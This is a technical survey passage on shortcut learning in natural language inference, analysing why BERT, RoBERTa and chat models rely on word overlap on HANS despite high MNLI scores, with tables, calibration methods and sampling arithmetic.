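Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, finetuned BERT-base on MNLI and tested it on HANS. With text alone, it labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment and was right on 52% overall, which works out to about 7% on the opposing pairs, where the correct label is non-entailment. They then added a meaning graph for each sentence, which records who did what to whom. The new models scored 83% on MNLI but labelled 86.6% of HANS pairs as non-entailment. Their overall HANS accuracy was 47%, which implies about 84% on the opposing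 pairs and only 10% on the supporting ones. Measured on the opposing pairs alone, the new models would have seemed much better, although their overall HANS accuracy was lower.

The opposite bias, towards answering "entailment", can look like extreme reliance on overlap. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGLM3-6B, a small chat model, with three solved examples in the prompt. The model scored 100% on supporting HANS pairs and 0% on opposing ones for all three heuristics, the largest gap possible. But it scored only 35.6% on a balanced sample of MNLI, so it was probably answering "entailment" to almost everything, whether or not the words overlapped.

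The way HANS merges labels can itself create a bias. A model that picks one of MNLI's three labels at random gets 33% of the supporting pairs and 67% of the opposing pairs right. Under the adding rule that Utama and colleagues use, a model that always gives each label a probability of one third would score 0% and 100%. Both models average 50%, so this bias alone cannot produce the zero-shot average of 62.6%, but it could produce high zero-shot accuracy on the opposing pairs.

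**A changed cut-off.** A fall in average accuracy on HANS does not prove that finetuning destroyed what the model knew about word order. Imagine ranking all HANS pairs by the probability the model gives to "yes" and accepting those above a cut-off. If finetuning lowers the cut-off for overlapping pairs without changing their ranking, the model accepts more and more of them, and its average falls towards 50%. Signal detection theory has a measure of how well a model separates two classes wherever the cut-off lies:

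$$d' = z(s) - z(100 - o)$$

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that scores 62.6% on both halves has a d′ of 0.64. The models that Kavumba and colleagues finetuned on 48 MNLI pairs scored 98.7% and 7.4%, which gives a d′ of 0.78. By this rough measure, the finetuned models separated valid from invalid inferences no worse than an unbiased zero-shot model with the reported average.

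The comparison assumes normally distributed scores, and small errors matter when an accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. The zero-shot model may have had a bias, in which case its d′ would be higher. For example, accuracies of 90% on supporting pairs and 35.2% on opposing pairs give a d′ of 0.90. The distinction matters for deciding whether finetuning erased knowledge or only stopped the model from using it, but it changes little for a user, because the finetuned model accepts most false inferences with overlapping words either way.

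### Correcting for the label words

Some of a prompted model's bias comes from the label words. Words that are common in the pretraining text tend to get higher probabilities, and the wording of the prompt also shifts these probabilities. In a sentiment classification example from *Unleashing the Multilingual Encoder Potential* (2023), a model given a blank input assigned a probability of 0.92 to "good" and 0.08 to "bad".

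Calibration corrects for this. The simplest version runs the prompt once with an empty or meaningless input and divides each label's probability by the result:

$$p_{\text{cal}}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{empty input})}$$

Calibration can remove a model's constant preference for a label word, but it can't give the model an ability it lacks. In the example of the dogs in the field, the label words "yes", "no" and "maybe" had probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose the empty prompt gives 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Dividing the first set by the second and rescaling gives 0.22, 0.44 and 0.33. The prediction changes from entailment to contradiction because "yes" was less likely with the sentences than without them. In this invented case the correction produces a mistake, since the caption does entail that there are animals outdoors.

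Correcting for word bias helps a great deal on average. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, tested Google's FlanT5-large with six prompts per task and many combinations of label words. They compared the empty-prompt correction with a method that uses unlabelled test pairs to weight the labels so that each has the same average probability.

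| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 45.2 | 43.5 | 65.4 |
| Empty prompt | 75.2 | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| Equal label averages | 78.5 | 69.8 | 79.1 |
| Best weights, chosen with the true labels | 79.4 | 70.8 | 82.3 |

On SNLI, the uncorrected model chose neutral too rarely. Correcting the label bias without labelled examples gave almost all the improvement that reweighting could give on the two inference sets.

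RoBERTa also favours some label words regardless of the input. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that correcting for this kind of bias improved RoBERTa-large's zero-shot performance by 26% across 24 datasets. In *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, He, Long and Roy (2024) changed the model instead of its outputs. They fed RoBERTa meaningless sentences, such as "This is an example sentence", and trained about 0.1% of its parameters to make the label words equally likely. Zero-shot performance on a Twitter dataset rose from 19.7% to 51.7%. Across eight datasets, the average gain was 9% without finetuning and 2% with prompt-based finetuning.

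The small gain after finetuning makes sense, because labelled examples already teach a model how often to use each label. This effect also makes it harder to compare RoBERTa before and after finetuning, because some of the change on HANS may come from correcting a general preference among "yes", "maybe" and "no", and the rest from learning the shortcut.

Calibration could separate the two effects if the weights came from an empty prompt or from ordinary MNLI pairs. Any remaining tendency to answer "yes" on HANS would then come from something about the HANS pairs, most likely their overlapping words. Weights chosen to make the model answer "entailment" on half of HANS could not separate the effects, because r would be 50% and the formula above would give a gap of zero however strongly the model relies on overlap. Neither He and colleagues nor Liusie and colleagues tested a challenge set, so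 their results do not show whether calibration would widen or narrow RoBERTa's zero-shot gap.

### Two meanings of zero-shot

For RoBERTa, zero-shot means the model has had no training on labelled examples of the task. FlanT5 and most current chat models have gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks written as instructions with correct answers. Liusie and colleagues note that some of the 1,836 tasks used to tune FlanT5 resembled the ones they tested. People still call such a model's results zero-shot when the prompt contains no examples, but the model may have been trained on thousands of labelled inference pairs. A large heuristic gap could then come from those pairs, and a small gap would not show that pretraining alone protects against the shortcut.

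The overlap is documented for at least one open model, OLMo-2-7B. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that its training data included E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. The paper studied a different surface cue, the grammatical pattern of the instruction. A model can learn to associate a sentence pattern with a subject and then respond to the pattern more than to the meaning. In one example, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?"

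In a controlled experiment, researchers finetuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements about entities, such as a city and its country. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the statements correctly in the familiar pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another subject. Replacing key words in the familiar pattern with their opposites lowered accuracy only to 93%. If the model had only memorised the pairs of entities, it would have done well in any pattern.

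Their test on E-SNLI is less conclusive. When they replaced words in the instruction with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 61% with instruction templates they classed as familiar and 46% with the others. They counted a template as familiar for a given question if the model had answered that question correctly with the template's original wording. This definition creates part of the gap, because a template that failed once will often fail again after a few words change. GPT-4o showed a similar gap, with scores of 44% and 21%, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model was trained on these data. For models of this kind, a zero-shot score can depend on how closely the test prompt resembles the training prompts.

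### Zero-shot results for chat models

Yuan and colleagues published one of the more detailed sets of zero-shot results on HANS. Their Shortcut Suite has 3,000 pairs for each of the three heuristics, half of them supporting and half opposing, plus tests for other cues such as negation and writing style. These are the lexical overlap results for six of their eight models, all of them now old:

| Model | MNLI sample (%) | Supporting (%) | Opposing (%) | Average (%) | Gap (points) |
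|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 98.4 | −3.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 81.3 | 97.7 | 89.5 | −16.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 69.5 | 83.8 | 76.7 | −14.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 96.2 | 75.1 | −42.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 99.0 | 42.2 | 70.6 | 56.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 66.9 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 26.2 |

Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-Chat-13B have similar averages but opposite biases. Mistral scored 96.2% on opposing pairs but 53.9% on supporting ones, so the first score alone would make it look excellent at resisting the shortcut. GPT-4 got nearly all the lexical overlap pairs right but was weaker on the narrower heuristics, with 73.5% on opposing subsequence pairs and 80.0% on opposing constituent pairs. LLaMA2-Chat-13B labelled almost every subsequence and constituent pair as entailment, so it got 6.0% and 0.8% of the opposing ones right.

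Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models use shortcuts more in zero-shot tests, but their results for the three LLaMA 2 models don't show a steady trend. On subsequence pairs, the gap was 26.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 93.7 for the 13-billion one and 7.8 for the 70-billion one.

Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and found a zero-shot accuracy of 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. When they added the meaning graphs to the prompt, accuracy rose to 87% on HANS and fell to 75% on MNLI. They list chance on MNLI as 33%, but their prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score about two thirds, not far below 75%.

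GPT-4o answered "no" more often on both sets, 1,759 more times on HANS and 2,274 more on MNLI. Judging from the changes in accuracy, roughly 1,600 of the extra answers on HANS were right and roughly 1,900 of those on MNLI were wrong. The shift would have looked like better reasoning if only HANS had been tested. Min and colleagues attribute it to the graphs, which exaggerate small differences in wording.

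*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both halves of HANS for LLaMA 3.1 8B finetuned on a small part of MNLI. The model scored 92.0% on MNLI and 69.6% on HANS, the latter 7 points above RoBERTa-large's zero-shot average. But the HANS score combines 99.9% on supporting pairs with 39.2% on opposing ones, a gap of 60.7 points. The paper gives no zero-shot score for the same model, so we can't tell how much of the gap finetuning added.

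## Why the training examples teach the shortcut

Very few of MNLI's training pairs resemble those in HANS, where the hypothesis contains only words from the premise. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) found 2,380 such pairs in MNLI, or 0.6% of the data, and 90% of these are entailments.

| Label | Training pairs | Pairs with full overlap | Expected number at K = 16 | Expected number at K = 512 |
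|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 130,541 | 2,139 | 0.26 | 8.39 |
| Neutral | 130,573 | 69 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Contradiction | 130,608 | 172 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Other counts differ. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 supporting pairs and 261 counterexamples. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports 727 counterexamples. The counts probably differ because of details such as how a program treats punctuation, capital letters and repeated words.

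The imbalance is greater for the narrower heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted 1,274 supporting pairs and 72 counterexamples for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. Subtracting the subsequence pairs from the overlap pairs leaves 884 supporting pairs and 189 counterexamples in which the hypothesis rearranges or skips words of the premise. These pairs most closely match the lexical overlap part of HANS, and 82% of them are entailments.

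Many of the counterexamples also give a model little reason to attend to word order. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a missing "not" means contradiction, while still treating all other overlapping pairs as entailments.

### What a small sample contains

At K = 512, a random sample of MNLI contains about 8.4 supporting pairs and 0.95 counterexamples. The chance that it contains no counterexample at all is

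$$\left(1 - \frac{69}{130{,}573}\right)^{512} \left(1 - \frac{172}{130{,}608}\right)^{512} \approx 0.39$$

So about two in five samples of this size contain no counterexamples to the overlap rule. If we use Tu and colleagues' count of 727, the expected number of counterexamples rises to 2.9 and the chance of having none falls to 6%. Counterexamples are also rare in QQP, where Tu and colleagues found 247 pairs of questions that share all their words but differ in meaning. A sample with K = 512 would contain about 0.55 such pairs on average.

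The ratio of supporting pairs to counterexamples is the same on average at every K. A larger sample therefore contains more examples of the overlap cue without making the cue more reliable. If a model needs several supporting pairs to learn the rule, this could explain why accuracy on opposing examples fell as Utama and colleagues added data.

It cannot explain a shortcut that appears with very small samples. At K = 16, a sample contains only 0.26 supporting pairs on average, and about three samples in four contain no pair with full overlap, supporting or opposing. Yet the models that Kavumba and colleagues finetuned on 48 pairs already had a gap of about 90 points.

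Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, saw a similarly early change in BERT-base. They used the usual prompt and label words for inference and ran each setting with three random seeds. They also tried balanced samples, in which pairs with full, high, low and no overlap were equally common. The figures are accuracy on HANS, with standard deviations:

| K | Supporting, ordinary sample (%) | Opposing, ordinary sample (%) | Supporting, balanced sample (%) | Opposing, balanced sample (%) |
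|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.5 | 53.1 | – | – |
| 16 | 73.2 ± 16.5 | 34.4 ± 13.9 | 95.6 ± 2.6 | 9.3 ± 5.7 |
| 32 | 98.3 ± 1.2 | 3.3 ± 2.8 | 82.2 ± 15.7 | 21.5 ± 13.4 |
| 64 | 99.4 ± 0.5 | 1.1 ± 1.1 | 69.8 ± 6.0 | 35.1 ± 3.8 |
| 128 | 99.9 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 95.7 ± 5.0 | 7.7 ± 5.2 |
| 256 | 98.1 ± 2.2 | 3.3 ± 3.9 | 84.9 ± 15.6 | 17.5 ± 21.5 |
| 512 | 100 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 86.8 ± 10.8 | 15.8 ± 16.5 |

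With ordinary samples, the heuristic gap grew from 4 points before finetuning to 39 at K = 16 and 95 at K = 32. By the strict count, 59% of samples with K = 32 contain no supporting pair with full overlap. If each run drew its own sample, the chance that all three samples contained at least one such pair is about 7%, though a looser count would raise it. These models therefore probably learned the shortcut from something other than full overlap.

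### Partial overlap as a possible cause

One possible source of the shortcut is partial overlap, which is much more common. This explanation is inferred from MNLI's statistics and has not been tested directly at small K.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose surface patterns in MNLI and then measured how often each one occurs with each label. In one pattern, the number of words the two sentences share is more than half the length of the shorter one. This pattern occurs in 38.7% of entailments, and 54% of the pairs that have it are entailments, so predicting entailment from it is right more often than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. A sample with K = 16 would have the pattern in about 6 of its 16 entailments and about 5 of its 32 other pairs. A model that learned from such a sample that more shared words make entailment more likely would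 be most confident on HANS, where the overlap is complete.

Rajaee and colleagues measured how accuracy varies with overlap after finetuning on all of MNLI. They sorted the pairs in SNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise:

| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT: entailment (%) | BERT: non-entailment (%) | RoBERTa: entailment (%) | RoBERTa: non-entailment (%) |
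|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Over 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

At low overlap, both models too often reject valid inferences, such as from "A couple sits in the grass" to "People are outside". Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse word-overlap bias. The three debiasing methods they tried reduced errors at full overlap but left this bias about as large as before. Some of the effect may be due to difficulty, because inferring that people sitting in the grass are outside takes more world knowledge than recognising a repeated phrase.

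Accuracy on entailments rises steadily, which fits a graded rule. The non-entailment columns fit it less well. BERT's accuracy is still 83.0% just below full overlap and drops to 13.3% at full overlap, whereas a graded rule alone would predict a gentler decline.

A model that checks the words of the hypothesis one by one could produce this pattern. "Two women in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball" shares 11 of its 12 words with a caption about two men, and the remaining word, "women", makes it false. When every word matches, the hypothesis can only be false because of their order, and a model that just looks for mismatches will answer "entailment". A model could learn this habit from almost any training pair, including pairs with little overlap, so the sample need not contain any pairs of the HANS kind. This explanation is also an inference.

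### Whether the bias comes from pretraining

Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the overlap bias does not come from pretraining, because BERT had almost no heuristic gap before finetuning. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because BERT averaged only 55.3% on HANS in that test, and random guessing would also produce no gap. The test shows that BERT did not apply the overlap rule when answering from this prompt, but pretraining may still have made some rules easier for it to learn than others.

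The balanced samples suggest that the overlap rule did not come only from correlations in the finetuning data. Overlap gives no information about the label in these samples, so a model that learned only from such correlations should not learn the rule. Balancing reduced the gap at every size from K = 32 upwards, though the results varied widely between runs. But at K = 512 the models still labelled 85.5% of HANS pairs as entailment, and at K = 16 the gap was larger with balanced samples than with ordinary ones.

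Balancing also failed to teach the models to use word order. Their average accuracy on HANS stayed between 51% and 53% at every K, below the zero-shot average, so balancing mainly made them answer "entailment" less often. It also lowered accuracy on MNLI, which was 53.2% at K = 512 compared with 61.4% for ordinary samples. The full-overlap counterexamples in a balanced sample must come from the same small pool in MNLI, where about half contain a negation that reveals the answer.

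### Which of two rules a model learns

Pretraining can influence what a model later learns, without biasing its zero-shot answers, by making one feature easier to use than another. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They distinguished a target feature, which always determines the correct label, from a spurious feature, which usually accompanies it in training. They hypothesized that which feature a model uses depends on how easily it can extract each one after pretraining and how often the training data contain the spurious feature without the target.

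They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the value of a feature for every example to someone who already has the model's representations. To compute it, they divide the examples into blocks and train a classifier on the earlier blocks to predict the feature in the next one:

$$\mathrm{MDL} = -\sum_i \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{feature values in block } i)$$

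Here θᵢ is the classifier trained on all blocks before block i. A classifier quickly learns an easy feature, so later blocks take few bits to encode and the total is low. The target feature's relative extractability is the MDL of the spurious feature divided by the MDL of the target, so it is above 1 when the target is easier to learn than the spurious feature.

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small neural network, without pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network stopped relying on the 2 when only 0.1% of the training data contradicted it. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is much harder to detect than the 2 (a relative extractability of about 0.001), the network kept making errors even when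 a large share of the data were counterexamples.

They then finetuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences are grammatical, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target is the correct use of "ever" and the spurious feature is a negative word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has the negative word but is ungrammatical. For each pair, they recorded the lowest rate of counterexamples at which a model became almost perfect. The easier the target was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the models needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

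Lovering and colleagues point out that these correlations do not prove that extractability causes the choice. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends their work to models that learn from a reward instead of correct labels and finds the same tendency.

For MNLI, the counterexample rate is 241 in 391,722, or 0.06%. The lowest nonzero rate in these experiments was higher, and at that rate a model avoided the spurious feature only if the target feature was about as easy to extract. It is surely harder to extract who did what to whom than which words two sentences share. The comparison is imperfect because the training data in the experiments never contained the target feature without the spurious one. In MNLI, however, 98% of entailments lack full word overlap, so a model must learn some other way to recognise them.

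In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how much pretraining a model needs before it favours grammar over surface features. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on an estimated 30 billion. They then trained each model on 20 tasks in which a grammatical rule and a surface rule fit the training data equally well. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained "the". Test sentences had only one of the two properties, so the predictions showed which rule the model had learned.

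Nearly all the models could learn the grammatical features when nothing competed with them, except for two features that models with less than 100 million words of pretraining handled badly. But in the ambiguous tasks, only RoBERTa-base regularly applied the grammatical rule, and it often applied the surface rule too.

Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with counterexamples to the surface rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule with between 0.1% and 0.3% counterexamples. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences.

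The choice also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length but readily used capitalisation and, to a lesser extent, the presence of a particular word. None of these tasks involved comparing two sentences, and Warstadt and colleagues expect the features that matter for inference to need more pretraining data than the ones they tested.

### How much the few counterexamples matter

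Tu and colleagues attribute most of pretrained models' robustness to MNLI's rare counterexamples. They finetuned models with classifier heads on all of MNLI for up to 20 epochs. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy on HANS was 62.5% for BERT-base and 77.1% for RoBERTa-large, compared with 49.9% for a BERT model without pretraining. They then removed more and more of the neutral and contradiction pairs, starting with those with the highest word overlap. After they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect.

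If the 6.4% refers to the whole training set, it is about 25,000 pairs, of which at most 727 have full overlap by the paper's count. The rest overlap only partly. So the experiment shows that non-entailments with high overlap protect against the shortcut, but not that the fully overlapping ones alone do. The result also fits the idea that models learn the shortcut from partial overlap, since removing these non-entailments makes partial overlap a better predictor of entailment.

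Counterexamples seem to help less with paraphrases. After training on QQP, the same pretrained models scored between 36% and 43% on PAWS, no better overall than the model without pretraining, which scored 40.6%. Tu and colleagues suggest that PAWS pairs take more examples to learn. When they trained directly on about 12,000 pairs from each challenge set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar.

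Rajaee and colleagues dispute the importance of counterexamples. They studied a debiasing method that first finetunes a model on all of MNLI and then continues on about 66,000 pairs that a simple word-based model failed to learn or learned and forgot. This second set contains a larger share of counterexamples than MNLI does, which might explain why the method works. To check, they removed high-overlap non-entailments from the second set:

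| Second stage of training | Pairs removed | BERT, opposing HANS pairs (%) | RoBERTa, opposing HANS pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.3 ± 4.6 | 48.2 ± 7.8 |
| Full second set | 0 | 55.9 ± 1.3 | 69.7 ± 2.3 |
| Without non-entailments at full overlap | 782 | 50.3 ± 2.0 | 66.1 ± 4.0 |
| Without non-entailments at 80% overlap or more | 6,350 | 51.1 ± 2.9 | 60.8 ± 2.8 |

They conclude that these examples are not the main reason the method works. For BERT, about four fifths of the improvement remained in both cases. For RoBERTa, removing the larger group eliminated about 40% of the improvement, which is hard to dismiss even with only three seeds. Accuracy on supporting pairs rose at the same time, from 88.1% to 95.9%, so RoBERTa's average on HANS barely changed.

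These results conflict with those of Tu and colleagues less than they seem to. Rajaee and colleagues removed the counterexamples only from the second stage, debiasing, after the models had seen them in the first, while Tu and colleagues kept them out of training. Models may need to see counterexamples at some point, but not again during debiasing.

### Changing the training data

Changing the training data and finetuning again is a more direct test of a cause than counts and correlations, which can only suggest one. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used this test in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* to decide between two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. Either BERT lacks the necessary grammatical information, or it has that information but finetuning on MNLI does too little to make the model use it. If the second explanation is right, adding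 a few examples of one construction to the training data should also improve performance on others.

Min et al. (2020) swapped the subject and object in hypotheses from MNLI and labelled each new sentence as not following from the original. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and finetuned BERT 15 times at each size. They compared these runs with 100 runs on the unchanged data.

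With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy on the opposing lexical overlap pairs of HANS rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, accuracy was 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the added pairs did not contain, from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases.

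The 405 pairs amount to about 0.1% of MNLI, not many more than the 241 to 261 counterexamples that the stricter counts already find there. So the kind of counterexample seems to matter as much as the number. When the subject and object are swapped, only word order distinguishes the two sentences, whereas a missing negation also changes which words appear. Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning random labels did not help, so the models needed more than evidence that overlap is unreliable.

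Accuracy on supporting pairs fell, however, and accuracy on passive sentences reached only 13%. Min, McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT may really lack the knowledge it needs for passives.

Zhang and Pavlick built training data in which overlap and entailment were more strongly correlated than in MNLI. They finetuned Llama-2-7B to write new pairs in the style of MNLI, then selected a set in which every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. When they trained a Llama-2-7B classifier further on this set, its accuracy on pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong label fell towards zero. This shows that a correlation in the data can produce the shortcut. But in their set full overlap predicted entailment perfectly and occurred in every entailment, while only 1.6% of entailments in MNLI have full overlap.

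Zhang and Pavlick's random samples of the generated data are closer to MNLI. In all the generated text, 3.9% of entailments had full overlap, more than twice the share in MNLI, but entailments made up 92% of the overlapping pairs, almost the same as MNLI's 90%. They had expected training on these samples to lower accuracy on HANS, but it did not do so consistently. In most settings, however, the same amount of original MNLI data gave better results.

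**Varying the strength of a correlation.** Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared training sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained an artificial pattern. They trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using supervised finetuning on correct answers and two methods, DPO and KTO, that learn from both good and bad answers. The table gives average accuracy over the three models, first at 10% and then at 90%:

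| Task and pattern | Supervised finetuning (%) | DPO (%) | KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a text: answers are always late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions about a text: correct answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
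| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: correct results are always from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |

A stronger correlation often didn't hurt performance. The models may still have used the patterns, because a model can add an unnecessary date to an answer and still be right. On HANS, by contrast, relying on the shortcut produces wrong answers. The largest fall in performance came from training a model to answer "no answer" nearly every time, which directly teaches it to answer ordinary questions wrongly. Shuieh and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size, method and data, so small differences may be due to chance.

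Ravuru and Srivastava first tested whether finetuned models use the patterns found in MNLI. GPT-4o edited sentence pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. Of 100 edited pairs checked, 94 had kept their label. Removing high overlap between the two sentences lowered the probability that the models gave to entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points. The edits often removed several patterns together, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of any one pattern.

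They then reduced the influence of the patterns during training. In the most successful method for natural language inference, a small auxiliary model predicts the label from the surface patterns alone, and training combines its prediction with the main model's. When the auxiliary model already predicts the correct label, the main model learns little from that sentence pair. The method also gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.6 points to 65.0% (standard deviation 4.4 over three seeds), and RoBERTa's rose by 4.1 points to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points.

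Because the training pairs stayed the same, the improvement is good evidence that surface correlations in MNLI contribute to the shortcut, but weaker evidence that BERT learned to use word order. Suppose that BERT originally scored 98.5% on supporting pairs and 6.3% on opposing ones, which matches its average of 52.4%. An unbiased model that separates the two kinds equally well, as measured by d′, would score about 63%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from BERT answering "entailment" less readily.

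## Why ordinary test sets do not show the loss

Researchers usually test a model on held-out pairs from the same collection as the training pairs, so counterexamples to the overlap rule are as rare in the test set as in the training data. The mistakes a model makes by following the rule therefore barely affect its score.

### Six pairs in 9,815

By the count of Zhang and Pavlick, 241 of MNLI's 391,722 training pairs are counterexamples with full overlap. MNLI's development set, the usual in-distribution test, has 9,815 pairs from the same genres. At the same rate, the number of such counterexamples in it is

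$$9{,}815 \times \frac{241}{391{,}722} \approx 6.$$

If q is the share of counterexamples in a test set, the overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{other}} + q\,A_{\text{opposing}}.$$

With q at about 0.0006, a model that went from getting all the counterexamples right to getting none right would lose 0.06 points. Over the course of finetuning, the MNLI score that Utama and colleagues measured rose by 33.2 points, or about 3,260 pairs. The loss is also well below the test's random error. For an accuracy of 84.3% on 9,815 pairs, the standard error is

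$$\sqrt{\frac{0.843 \times 0.157}{9{,}815}} \approx 0.0037,$$

or 0.37 points, six times the largest possible loss.

Learning the shortcut can even raise the score. If supporting pairs with full overlap are as common in the development set as in the training set, the development set has about 54 of them. Suppose a model starts at 62.6% accuracy on both the supporting and the opposing pairs with full overlap, then follows the shortcut without exception. It gets about 20 more supporting pairs right and about 4 more opposing pairs wrong, which raises its ordinary test score by 0.17 points.

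Looking at the six counterexamples separately would not help much. A model with a true accuracy of 39% on such pairs would still get all six wrong about one time in twenty, and about half of the known counterexamples contain a negation that reveals the answer. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the validation data had only two examples of each rare group, so a long search over settings could pick a model that got both right by chance.

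This arithmetic assumes the damage is confined to pairs with full overlap. Pairs with high but incomplete overlap are more common. Rajaee and colleagues counted 6,350 non-entailments with at least 80% overlap in the part of MNLI they used for debiasing. The whole of MNLI must contain at least that many, so the development set should have at least 159. A model that failed all 159 would lose 1.6 points.

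The actual loss is probably much smaller. In their tests on SNLI, BERT failed on most non-entailments only when the overlap was complete. Even if the development set had 800 such pairs, a drop of ten points on them would lower the overall score by only 0.8 points. A looser definition of overlap therefore makes the loss larger, but it is still very small compared with a gain of 33 points.

### A hundred models with the same score

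It is also hard to tell from the test score which of several models has learned the shortcut. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen finetuned 100 copies of BERT, shows this most clearly. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on all of MNLI for three epochs. They differed only in the random starting weights of the classifier head and the order of the training examples.

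The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong. In one of the 526, a high-overlap pair, the premise says that a man left one horse behind and borrowed another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names.

On the opposing lexical overlap pairs in HANS, the same models differed widely:

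| Pairs | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS: subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| HANS: premise with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| HANS: premise with a relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| HANS: premise with a conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| HANS: passive premise | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Across all five constructions, the worst copy scored 5% and the best 55%. On six test pairs, that difference is three pairs, or 0.03 points of MNLI score. The copies' MNLI scores varied by 1.2 points, or about 118 pairs, for reasons mostly unrelated to the shortcut.

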